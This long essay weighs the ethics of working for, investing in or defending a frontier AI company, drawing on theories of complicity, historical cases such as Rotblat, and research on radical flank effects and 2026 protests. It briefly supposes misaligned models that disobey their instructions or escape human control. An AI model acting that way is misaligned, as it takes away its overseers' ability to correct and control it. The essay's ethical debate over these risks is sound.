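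In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that people are complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrong and know, or culpably fail to know, that they are doing so. They needn't share the wrongdoer's purpose. Lepora and Goodin's 2017 summary of the book distinguishes accomplices from co-principals, who commit the wrong together and each bear full responsibility for it.

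An online guide, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how freely people act and how much they know. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not responsible for it, and so is not to blame. Someone who helps freely and knowingly, without sharing the robbers' aims, is still to blame under the first half of the formula. The second half doesn't increase with the badness of the wrong, so the formula is better for sorting cases than for calculating blame.

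A contribution is essential if the wrong would not have happened without it in any similar situation. It is potentially essential if it would have mattered only if events had gone differently. For example, the presence of a back-up assassin is potentially essential when the first assassin hits the target, because the back-up would have mattered only if the first had missed.

Complicity arguments apply to Anthropic only if the company is doing something wrong. The most likely wrong is exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent. Someone who thinks Anthropic lowers everybody's risk may deny that this is wrong, and so see nothing for its staff to be complicit in.

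### Five kinds of supporter

The table assumes, for the sake of argument, that building frontier models is wrong.

| Supporter | Contribution to building frontier models | Would someone else supply it? | Knowledge of the danger | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training engineer | Direct and central | Partly, since skilled people are scarce | High | Building more capable models |
| Alignment researcher | Indirect, through more useful products and a better reputation | Less easily, if few people can do the work | High | Making the models safe |
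| Investor | Large only when buying new shares | Usually | Moderate to high | Profit, and sometimes influence or money to donate |
| Paying user | Tiny | Almost always | Often low | Getting a task done |
| Public defender | Indirect, through recruits and political trust | Depends on the defender's reputation | Varies | Helping the company succeed |

The pre-training engineer has the most to answer for, and may be a co-principal rather than an accomplice. A getaway driver who never enters the bank still belongs to the gang. Engineers can't plead ignorance either. Nolan quotes Samuel Marks as saying that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

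An alignment researcher knows as much but has a different aim. The formula counts only contributions to the wrong, so making models safer does not count in the researcher's favour. Lepora and Goodin treat the result as provisional and weigh it against whatever good the person does. Kutz's principle is harsher, because a researcher who helps prepare Claude for release has intentionally joined the project.

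An investor's responsibility depends on when they invested. Someone who buys a few shares on Nasdaq today neither funds Anthropic nor has any real say in it. An early investor who knew the founders' plan and funded it comes much closer to authorising what they did.

Paying users resemble the donors to the assassination fund in that no single payment matters, but they aren't paying for the harm. A lawyer who uses Claude to summarise a contract has not asked anyone to build superintelligence. But Lepora and Goodin don't require a shared purpose for complicity, so a subscriber who is convinced that Anthropic may kill everyone bears some responsibility, though much less than the engineer.

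Someone who publicly defends a frontier developer may contribute nothing to any wrong it does. Lepora and Goodin don't count approving of a wrong as complicity unless the approval has some effect on it. Praise from an obscure blogger probably has none, but praise from a respected safety researcher may contribute by persuading a graduate to take a job at the company or a senator to worry less about it.

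### When someone else would do it

"If I don't, someone else will" is partly a claim about effects, and it can understate them. Suppose an engineer's work is worth 100 units to an AI company and the next candidate's is worth 90. By taking the job, the engineer adds 10 units to that company. The rejected candidate then gets a job at another AI company and displaces someone whose work is worth 80, who goes to work for a bank. The two companies now have 190 units of work instead of 170, so the engineer has added 20. If AI companies are so short of staff that nobody leaves the field, the engineer adds the full 100.

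Being replaceable removes the harm of contributing only if an equally able person would otherwise have done the work and does not do similar work elsewhere. This is rare for people with scarce skills but more common for funding.

Contributing to a harm may be wrong even if the contributor is replaceable and the harm would have happened anyway. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither makes a difference to whether he dies, but both clearly act wrongly. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

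George's case is harder, because his rival never acts if George takes the job. Under Lepora and Goodin's distinction, George's work would contribute to the weapons without being essential to them, since they would exist without him. A looter who takes a television that the next looter would have taken has still stolen it. Being replaceable can reduce George's blame, but it doesn't mean he had no part in the weapons.

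Parfit also thought that, when choosing how to do good, people should take into account whether others could replace them. In one of his examples, four people are needed to rescue 100 trapped miners, and a fifth is ready to step in. Any of the five who could save ten other people alone should leave the miners to the remaining four. An alignment researcher whom Anthropic could easily replace should therefore look for work that nobody else will do, perhaps at a regulator or an independent evaluator.

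A separate problem is whether a contribution can be wrong when its effects are too small to notice. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain imperceptibly, and together they cause agony. Each could say that no victim noticed his contribution. Parfit argued that an act can still be wrong because of effects too small to notice.

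A subscription to Claude could be like one of those buttons. Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so a customer who pays $240 a year provides about one part in 280 million. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of the company's business raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and that each dollar of revenue contributed equally. That would mean 80 million expected deaths, or about 0.3 for each such customer.

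If the business lowered the risk by one point instead, the same subscription would save 0.3 lives. The small size of the payment therefore doesn't excuse a subscriber, who has reason to feel guilty only if Anthropic makes things worse overall.

### Limits on choosing the lesser evil

Lepora and Goodin (2015) hold that contributing to a wrong may be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. Their model case is an aid worker who lets a warlord take some of the supplies because other people would starve without the rest. But they insist that the aid worker still does something wrong, even with pure intentions.

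Most ethicists who accept lesser-evil justifications require the harm prevented to be much greater than the harm done. A company that would halve the risk of disaster might pass that test, but one that would cut it from 95 to 90 percent probably would not. The justification also fails if a less harmful option would achieve the same result, so joining Anthropic to do safety research is harder to defend if the same research could be done elsewhere. Many ethicists also think it is worse to use people as a means than to harm them as a side effect. This distinction favours Anthropic because the company gains nothing from the danger itself.

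The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, also restricts the defence of necessity for anyone who recklessly or negligently brought about the emergency. By the same reasoning, a developer that sped up the race can't treat it as a circumstance it had no part in creating. This objection counts more against Anthropic's founders, who decided to add a competitor, than against a researcher who joined in 2025, when the race was well under way.

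Consent also matters. Jim's captives beg him to accept the offer, because all 20 will die if he refuses, but the public has made no such plea to Anthropic. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing people to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but most people gain from having roads.

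By Hansson's standard, Anthropic would have to show that its presence benefits even a farmer who will never use Claude. Lowering the farmer's chance of being killed would be a good start but not enough, because a fair system would also give the farmer some say and some share of the gains.

Hannah Arendt, who wrote about responsibility under dictatorship, warned in 1964 that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil. Anthropic's supporters can guard against this by continuing to say what they think is wrong with the company and deciding in advance what would make them stop supporting it.

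### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith took a job helping to design Claude's character while believing that Anthropic might help cause human extinction. Whether the company does more good than harm was "not a decisive crux" for him. He cared more about whether his own work there would do good. He knew people doing valuable safety work in institutions he thought more likely than Anthropic to be harmful overall.

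He also raised the objection that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case the job of writing better ones wouldn't help much. He still thought the work was worth trying, partly because some models might do terrible things while obeying badly written instructions, and partly because he was unusually well suited to it.

Carlsmith is right to separate his own effect from the company's, since a doctor can do good in a bad prison. But he also believes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, so by his own account there is a wrong he could be complicit in. His post reads like a lesser-evil justification and works best as one. He wrote that everyone who works at Anthropic should face the danger "directly", and that humanity is not ready for this kind of work.

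He took sensible precautions. He published his reservations so that his move would not look like an endorsement, and planned his finances so that he could afford to leave. He also agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for what he wrote about his work there. He could publish freely on other subjects, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself.

His conditions for leaving are less satisfactory. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing what he wanted, and that he hoped he would admit it if the move proved a mistake. But he didn't name any action by Anthropic that would show the move was a mistake. About three months after he started, the company dropped its promise to pause.

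Another employee, who joined in 2021, did write down conditions for leaving. They included Anthropic severely or wilfully violating its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), misleading the public about it, or abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. Pay and pledged donations would not count as reasons to stay. After the company rewrote the RSP in 2026, a critic asked what could still count as a violation. Because the company can rewrite a policy, an employee's limit is more reliable if it is tied to something the company does, such as training a more capable model after failing a particular test.

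### Tallinn's reasons for investing

Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and longtime funder of AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so without him Anthropic would probably have raised the money from venture capitalists. His donations grow with his wealth, and his AI investments make him richest if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work most needs money.

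The calculation is quite persuasive. Suppose an investor puts in $1 million, but $950,000 of it would otherwise have come from somebody else, so the company gains only $50,000. If the shares grow twentyfold and the investor donates half the proceeds, safety work gets $10 million, 200 times what the company gained. Even if only half the investment was replaceable, safety work would get 20 times what the company gained. These numbers are invented, but the investment would do more harm than good only if a dollar of AI capital did far more damage than a dollar of safety funding could repair.

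Tallinn conceded that an objection from functional decision theory was fair. The theory tells people to choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. One worried investor may be replaceable, but if every worried investor invests for that reason, their combined money may build the company. In that case, they should judge the policy of investing by the effect of all the money it brings in.

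The computer scientist Wei Dai, whose refusal to invest prompted the concession, doesn't accept that reasoning because he thinks people's decisions are rarely linked closely enough for the theory to apply. But the objection doesn't depend on the theory, since it is also supported by Parfit's claim about sets of acts and by the ordinary thought that people shouldn't make exceptions for themselves. The objection is weaker than it looks in this case, though, because venture capitalists don't share the worry and could have replaced the entire group.

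Dai's own reasons for declining are stronger. He did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, become involved in something he thought increased the danger, or bias his judgement. A venture capitalist could have supplied the money Tallinn invested, but not his reputation as someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously.

Tallinn hesitated at the time because investing might signal approval, and he discussed the investment with Yudkowsky and Soares. He later conceded that having such investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he was not sure. He also said it was not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined. His argument is a stronger defence against the charge that he funded dangerous development than against the charge that his reputation gave Anthropic credibility.

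### Coxon's reasons for leaving

Coxon, a 27-year-old pre-training researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that he was leaving the AI industry.

He was milder in interviews. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). He didn't think it was cutting corners on safety, but he feared that competition would eventually force it to cut them.

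These statements are consistent if the wrong lies in the race itself, because a careful developer is still taking part in it. Coxon's job also contributed most directly to making models more capable, so his decision fits the theories of complicity well. It does not necessarily mean that Evan Hubinger, who agreed with him about the danger but stayed, made the wrong choice, because Hubinger's job is to make models safer.

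Coxon's motives are easier to trust than most. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

Withdrawing his labour probably had little effect, since Anthropic can hire other engineers, but his testimony mattered more. His first post had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count, compared with about 1 million for Sharma's resignation.

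However, public attention does not guarantee influence. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development, but according to paddo, Sanders was already drafting one.

Forlini's (2026) complaint that Coxon had not said what people should do is a little unfair. Coxon's posts suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and he told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could begin by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement. But he left most of the work of bringing such measures about to others.

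Coxon also can't take back his earlier work on either company's models, even by resigning. Lepora and Goodin consider how reversible a contribution is when they assess complicity. Warning the public is probably the closest he can come to repairing what he did.

### Rotblat's reasons for leaving

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he thought an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one. He left the project once he knew that Germany would not build a bomb, departing Los Alamos on Christmas Eve 1944.

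Rotblat later said that another reason had been troubling him since March, when General Leslie Groves, the project's director, remarked at a dinner that its main purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. He therefore no longer shared the project's purpose as he understood it, and the danger that had justified his work had gone.

Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project partly because of a belief that could be proved false, and he left when it was. Supporters of Anthropic rarely have such a clear test. They take part because they think a less careful developer would otherwise lead, and there will nearly always be such a rival. To follow Rotblat's example, they would have to say what evidence would show that this reason no longer applied. It might be a verified agreement among the leading developers, or proof that Anthropic's rivals had become as careful as Anthropic.

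His departure did not stop or noticeably delay the bomb, and it did not warn anybody. Security officers suspected him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and he agreed to keep his reasons to himself. His colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he published a full account only in 1985. If only consequences count, leaving achieved almost nothing at the time, but it meant that he was not working on the bomb when the United States dropped it on Hiroshima.

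Rotblat later recalled that some scientists stayed on the Manhattan Project because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He also came to doubt his own reason for joining, because he thought the bomb would not have deterred Hitler. A lesser-evil argument can be mistaken from the start even if it is sincere and includes a clear condition for stopping.

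### The charge of keeping one's hands clean

People who refuse to take part may also be failing in their responsibilities. The sociologist Max Weber argued in 1919 that anyone who enters politics must answer for the foreseeable results of their actions, even if they meant well. One defender of Anthropic made a similar argument about AI online, saying that if everyone who fears extinction stays away from frontier developers, the main effect is to leave the work to people who don't fear it, and any delay is a smaller effect.

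Even a safety job with little power may have some value. In another online exchange, a defender of such jobs said that people in them can see what a company is doing, influence colleagues over lunch and expose reckless behaviour. A critic replied that this is worthwhile only if those employees eventually resist, and asked, "If not now, when?" Hubinger and Marks gave a partial answer when they publicly backed Coxon, but their support did not stop Anthropic from training more capable models.

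Williams later considered the charge that people like George are self-indulgent. He thought it was fair if a person cares mainly about having a clear conscience, but that people can also refuse because they care about the possible victims. An engineer who turns down Anthropic to feel innocent is open to the charge, but one who refuses because they believe the work will get people killed is not, even if they are wrong about the effects.

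Aid agencies faced a version of this choice in 1994, after the genocide in Rwanda. Many of the killers had fled to refugee camps in neighbouring Zaire, where they controlled the food supply and used it to regain strength. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew in November. Other sections stayed for some months to treat the refugees and press for changes. The sections had much the same information and principles, and it is hard to say that either choice was irresponsible.

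The doctors who left knew that other agencies were ready to treat the refugees. The charge of caring more about clean hands than about helping is strongest against someone whose work nobody else would do. If only one researcher available to Anthropic could find a dangerous flaw in its next model, that researcher would need a very good reason to refuse. Few people are in that position, and those who are might be able to do the same work for an outside evaluator.

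Refusing also leaves time for other work. Rotblat turned to medical physics, and in 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed arms control. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash in 1995. It would be hard to accuse him of caring only about his own innocence. That accusation better fits someone who turns down a safety job at Anthropic, is glad to have no part in the danger, and then does nothing to reduce it.

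## Radical flank effects and the split in the AI safety movement

Someone who refuses to work for a frontier developer may campaign against it instead. Even without winning a ban, the campaign can change how politicians and the public treat people who want milder measures. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, meaning the help or harm that a movement's radical wing does to its moderate wing.

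A positive effect can come from contrast, as a demand for independent audits may sound extreme until somebody else demands that the data centres close. It can also come from pressure, when a company or government facing disruption decides to deal with its most reasonable opponents. Martin Luther King openly used this pressure in his 1963 letter from a Birmingham jail, warning that if white Americans rejected nonviolent campaigners, millions of black Americans would turn to black nationalism. A negative effect usually occurs when people blame the moderates for what the radicals do and stop listening to either.

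### What studies of other movements found

*Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), by the sociologist Herbert Haines, tracks the outside funding of seven American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Donations to moderate groups rose as riots and Black Power spread in the later 1960s, when they should have fallen if radicals had damaged the movement. Much of the new money came from foundations, companies and the federal government. The National Urban League, one of the most conventional groups, received more money, while the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which had become far more radical, lost much of its income.

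Haines concluded that the turmoil had pushed established institutions into funding moderate groups. That is plausible, but the same years brought new civil rights laws, federal anti-poverty programmes and King's assassination, any of which could have prompted donors to give. Money is also only one measure of success. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in the same decade drove enough white voters to the Republicans to decide the 1968 presidential election, so the unrest may have lost the moderates a friendly president even if it increased their funding.

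Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested the contrast mechanism in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants. They kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied whether another group in the movement had radical aims or used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Radical aims alone didn't have this effect.

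These participants answered a questionnaire just after reading short descriptions, which is very different from voting or donating. In six earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them. Both results can be true if radicals make themselves unpopular while making their milder allies look better.

*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), by Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, tested the effect on a real campaign in Britain. They surveyed about 1,400 people before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil activists stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing gantries above it. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder group, rose from about 50 to 53 percent. People who had become more aware of Just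 Stop Oil tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. But the survey had no comparison group that missed the protests, and a United Nations climate summit was in the news that week.

Violent radical flanks seem to have different effects. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 with far-reaching aims, such as overthrowing a government. Campaigns with an armed group fighting alongside them were no more likely to succeed overall. They attracted fewer participants, and campaigns with fewer participants succeeded less often. The comparison can't prove that the armed groups kept people away, since harsh repression could cause both armed resistance and low participation. The findings also may not apply to campaigns to regulate an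 industry, which is very different from toppling a government.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of protests against AI, so applying the findings to them is a guess. The findings on tactics and aims still bear on a common argument for the oppose-all position, that asking for a worldwide ban makes audits and speed limits look moderate. MIRI and ControlAI have radical aims but use ordinary tactics, drafting treaties and lobbying legislators. If the experiments carry over, the two groups' demands alone won't make anyone else look more reasonable. But the experiments measured first impressions, so they couldn't detect an idea becoming respectable over several years.

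The British result also depended on people knowing about the radicals. Just Stop Oil had been in the national news for months, while most people have probably never heard of any group that protests against AI.

### Who the moderates are

In most movements that sociologists have studied, neither radicals nor moderates take part in what they oppose, so radicals who help the moderates help their own cause. Friends of the Earth, for example, doesn't drill for oil. But in the AI dispute, the best-known advocate of a position between "carry on" and "stop" is a company that builds the technology.

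If the public sees Anthropic as the moderate wing, protesters who demand a ban could make Amodei's proposals look like the sensible middle. That might help pass a law on outside evaluators. It might also bring Anthropic recruits, customers and political trust, all of which it can use to build more capable models. The public could come to see another organisation as the moderate wing instead, and campaigners who want a halt should care a great deal about which one it is.

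| Who might gain from looking moderate | What they would gain | Would it help bring about a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Recruits, customers and political trust | Only if it used the trust to support limits on itself |
| Outside evaluators, such as METR | Access and authority | Partly, since a halt needs inspectors, but a favourable review may also reassure people |
| Advocacy groups, such as ARI | Donations and meetings with legislators | Yes, if modest laws lead to stricter ones |
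| The legislators behind the SAFE AI Act | Votes for the bill | Yes, since it would let a regulator limit the growth of capabilities |

How much Anthropic's gain matters depends on how hard alignment is. In the earlier comparison, if alignment was very hard, a small change in the chance of a halt mattered more than a large change in who came first. An alignment pessimist should therefore judge a protest almost entirely by whether it makes a halt more likely. The trade-off was much closer if alignment was moderately hard, so someone who expects that also has to consider whether a protest against Anthropic would put a less careful company in the lead.

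Protesters have some control over who benefits. Asking for a particular bill outside Anthropic's headquarters gives legislators a way to respond, while asking only for Anthropic to behave better lets the company decide what counts as a response.

### Insiders and outsiders in other industries

Activists have often divided work between people who cause trouble for a company and people who negotiate with it. In 1987 the Citizens' Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste began a campaign called "McToxics", which made McDonald's foam hamburger boxes a problem for the company. In 1990 the Environmental Defense Fund, a more conventional group, began helping McDonald's find ways to reduce its waste, without payment. McDonald's agreed to give up the boxes that November.

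For a while, the AIDS group ACT UP both protested against the government and worked with it. In October 1988 its members besieged the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and police arrested more than 170 people. Members who had taught themselves the science later won seats on committees that oversaw government drug trials. By 1992 some of them had left to form the Treatment Action Group, after other members complained that they had grown too close to officials and drug companies.

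In both cases the target could give the activists what they wanted and stay in business. McDonald's went on selling hamburgers, and ACT UP wanted drug companies to develop more products. But a frontier developer that agreed to a halt would have to stop making the better models its investors are paying for.

The American campaign against smoking is a closer parallel. In 1997 Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids joined talks between cigarette companies and state attorneys general. The talks produced a proposed settlement worth $368.5 billion over 25 years. The companies would accept FDA regulation in return for protection from some lawsuits. C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, thought the deal gave the industry too much. Congress tried to write a tougher version, the companies turned against it, and the bill died in the Senate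 in June 1998. Later that year 46 states settled for about $206 billion without FDA regulation, which Congress did not authorise until 2009.

In *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001), Michael Pertschuk blames infighting among health advocates for wasting the opportunity. Opponents of the deal can answer that they kept the courts open to people the industry had harmed. Either way, Myers and his critics had not agreed on the minimum terms they would accept by the time the companies made an offer. Safety and consumer groups made a sensible attempt to avoid the same mistake in September 2026, when they sent Senate leaders a letter setting out their minimum terms for an AI law.

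When Congress finally passed the tobacco law, the market leader, Philip Morris, supported it, and rivals complained that it would lock in the company's dominance. Some health groups worked alongside Philip Morris on the bill without treating the company as part of the movement against smoking. Campaigners could treat Anthropic the same way, accepting its help with a particular law without taking on any obligation to it.

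### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers, campaigners and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to achieve recursive self-improvement while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

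The Center for AI Safety organised the statement but did not emphasise this at first. On the day of publication, its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the centre had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), said the centre had led the effort. About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 by the 24th (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

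The people who signed the list hold surprisingly different views on AI. Nate Soares of MIRI, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI all want an international halt. Guillaume Verdon, who under the name Beff Jezos founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, wants nearly the opposite, and George Hotz, a programmer who runs an AI hardware company, wants roughly what Verdon does. Other signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted that AI will wipe out humanity, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the head of the Authors Guild, and Christopher Kutz, the philosopher of complicity. Dan Hendrycks said in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is the greater good.

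This breadth makes the statement harder to dismiss. For months, critics had accused people who warned about AI of working for the AI companies. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of attacks after Coxon's resignation, in which safety advocates were accused of running a paid campaign to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston found that industry insiders and political groups were spreading the accusation, and that it had persuaded several politicians and people in the White House.

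A company that many people regarded as the moderate wing was therefore making campaigners look like its lobbyists, whereas usually it is radicals who embarrass moderates. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answered the charge by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10 percent or higher. Publicly denouncing Anthropic, as Johnston did by signing the statement, is a cruder reply but probably a more effective one with people who don't read surveys.

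The coalition's breadth made its statement vague. People can endorse its complaint about "self-serving regulation" for opposite reasons. The Center for AI Safety objects that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, as Constantin reports. An accelerationist is more likely to object that Anthropic wants too much regulation, which would hurt start-ups. A senator who read the statement would learn that many eminent people distrust Anthropic, but it would not help them decide how to vote on SAFE.

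The signatories also singled out Anthropic. In their introduction, they acknowledge that its rivals are racing too, but justify the focus by saying that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. That is a fair reason to test its claims harder than anyone else's. But it also creates an awkward incentive for the industry, because a company could have avoided the statement by never claiming to be careful.

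Some signatories hold subtler views than the text they signed. Geoffrey Irving's proposal for a conditional pause requires some company to be willing to go first. Soares published separate criticism the next day under the name So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He wrote that he was unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors, but was confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

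This test is more useful than the one the statement provides, because it assumes for the sake of discussion that the lesser-evil argument is right and is about what would follow. Soares thinks Amodei fails it. In September, the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If Amodei believes that his company must race because governments won't act, he should give the public his own estimate of that chance, 10 to 25 percent, every time somebody asks.

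Anthropic has answered its critics mostly in general terms. Its spokesperson repeated the race-to-the-top argument to Nolan and said that "we remain true to our vision". In an earlier reply to Coxon, in September, Anthropic claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM described as setting out when to slow development. Seven months before that reply, the company had removed the policy's requirement to pause. Neither reply addressed the charge that Anthropic had lobbied for weak laws.

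### The protests

Climate and community groups were the first to protest at Anthropic's offices. On 9 November, members of Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change and Planet Over Profit occupied the lobby of the company's New York office to oppose its share offering and AI billionaires. They could oppose the offering without believing in superintelligence. *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC* (Pak, 2026) reports that about a dozen people went inside and one or two dozen more protested on the street.

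On 19 November, Anthropic's first day of trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. By the afternoon the crowd had thinned, and protesters from Stop AI, a group that uses civil disobedience, were blocking the front doors. Police arrested at least four people, including the group's co-founder Guido Reichstadter (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Reichstadter had gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025.

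A second hunger strike began there on about 23 November. According to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), Elliot Callender, 22, called on Anthropic to stop training and developing AI and to spend at least 80 percent of its "cash and revenue" on lobbying for a treaty. Several other people fasted with Callender on Thanksgiving.

The demands were more flexible than they sounded. Callender listed eight conditions and promised to eat if any one of them was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Callender also wanted Anthropic to warn that AI might kill everyone, which would cost the company far less than 80 percent of its revenue. Its prospectus already warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan notes, so the main change would be to warn customers too.

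Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run on 30 November, a week into the fast. Callender was still not eating on 2 December, so the delay evidently didn't meet any of the conditions. The protests and the statement probably didn't cause the delay, since Amodei gave other reasons for it and had been writing about pacing since September. The protests also didn't stop the flotation.

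Only surveys could show whether any of this produced a radical flank effect. The tactics were mild compared with the property destruction in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. A hunger strike puts only the striker at risk, and blocking a lobby for an afternoon inconveniences a few hundred people. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) observed a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

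Many advocates expect drastic measures to backfire, which explains that gap better than some critics' view that they don't believe their own warnings. They have some reason to expect this, because a few people can damage everyone else's reputation. WIRED reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI. Research on armed movements gives no grounds to think violence would help, and a movement that mainly asks governments to enforce a law has more to lose from lawbreaking than most.

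Protest can also affect a developer's own employees. Anthropic's early staff came mostly from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, so some of the employees walking past Callender probably have friends who agree with the strike. These employees are much easier to influence than the general public. Surveys of public opinion would miss effects such as an employee asking a harder question at the next staff meeting.

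### Money and jobs

Many groups that might criticise Anthropic could soon receive money from people who own its shares. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic listed a large charge for the matching in the figures it gave prospective investors.

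These sums are large for the field. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to all its causes, including AI safety. The co-founders' pledge was worth about 14 times as much at the offering price. If Anthropic's value falls from $1.5 trillion to $1 trillion, the pledge shrinks to about $75 billion. A successful campaign for a halt would probably shrink it much further, so a charity that expected to depend on these donations would put its own income at risk by campaigning for one.

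The existing funders also have ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, who founded Coefficient Giving with Cari Tuna, was an early investor. Pollard reports that a spokesperson said the couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it personally. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

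Hendrycks has claimed that some groups were afraid to sign the MisAnthropic Statement. The claim is plausible, but outsiders will struggle to check it, because a group that is afraid to sign is unlikely to say so. Groups also had other reasons not to sign. An evaluator such as METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to inspect its models and would look biased if it signed a denunciation. Some people who share the signatories' fears think Anthropic does more good than harm.

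Past funding doesn't guarantee silence. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars in 2022 and 2023, and the centre later organised the statement. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose president and chair both signed. The institute could be blunt because it had received a very large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a critic of racing. The prospect of future funding may influence groups more than past funding does, and it is harder to see from outside.

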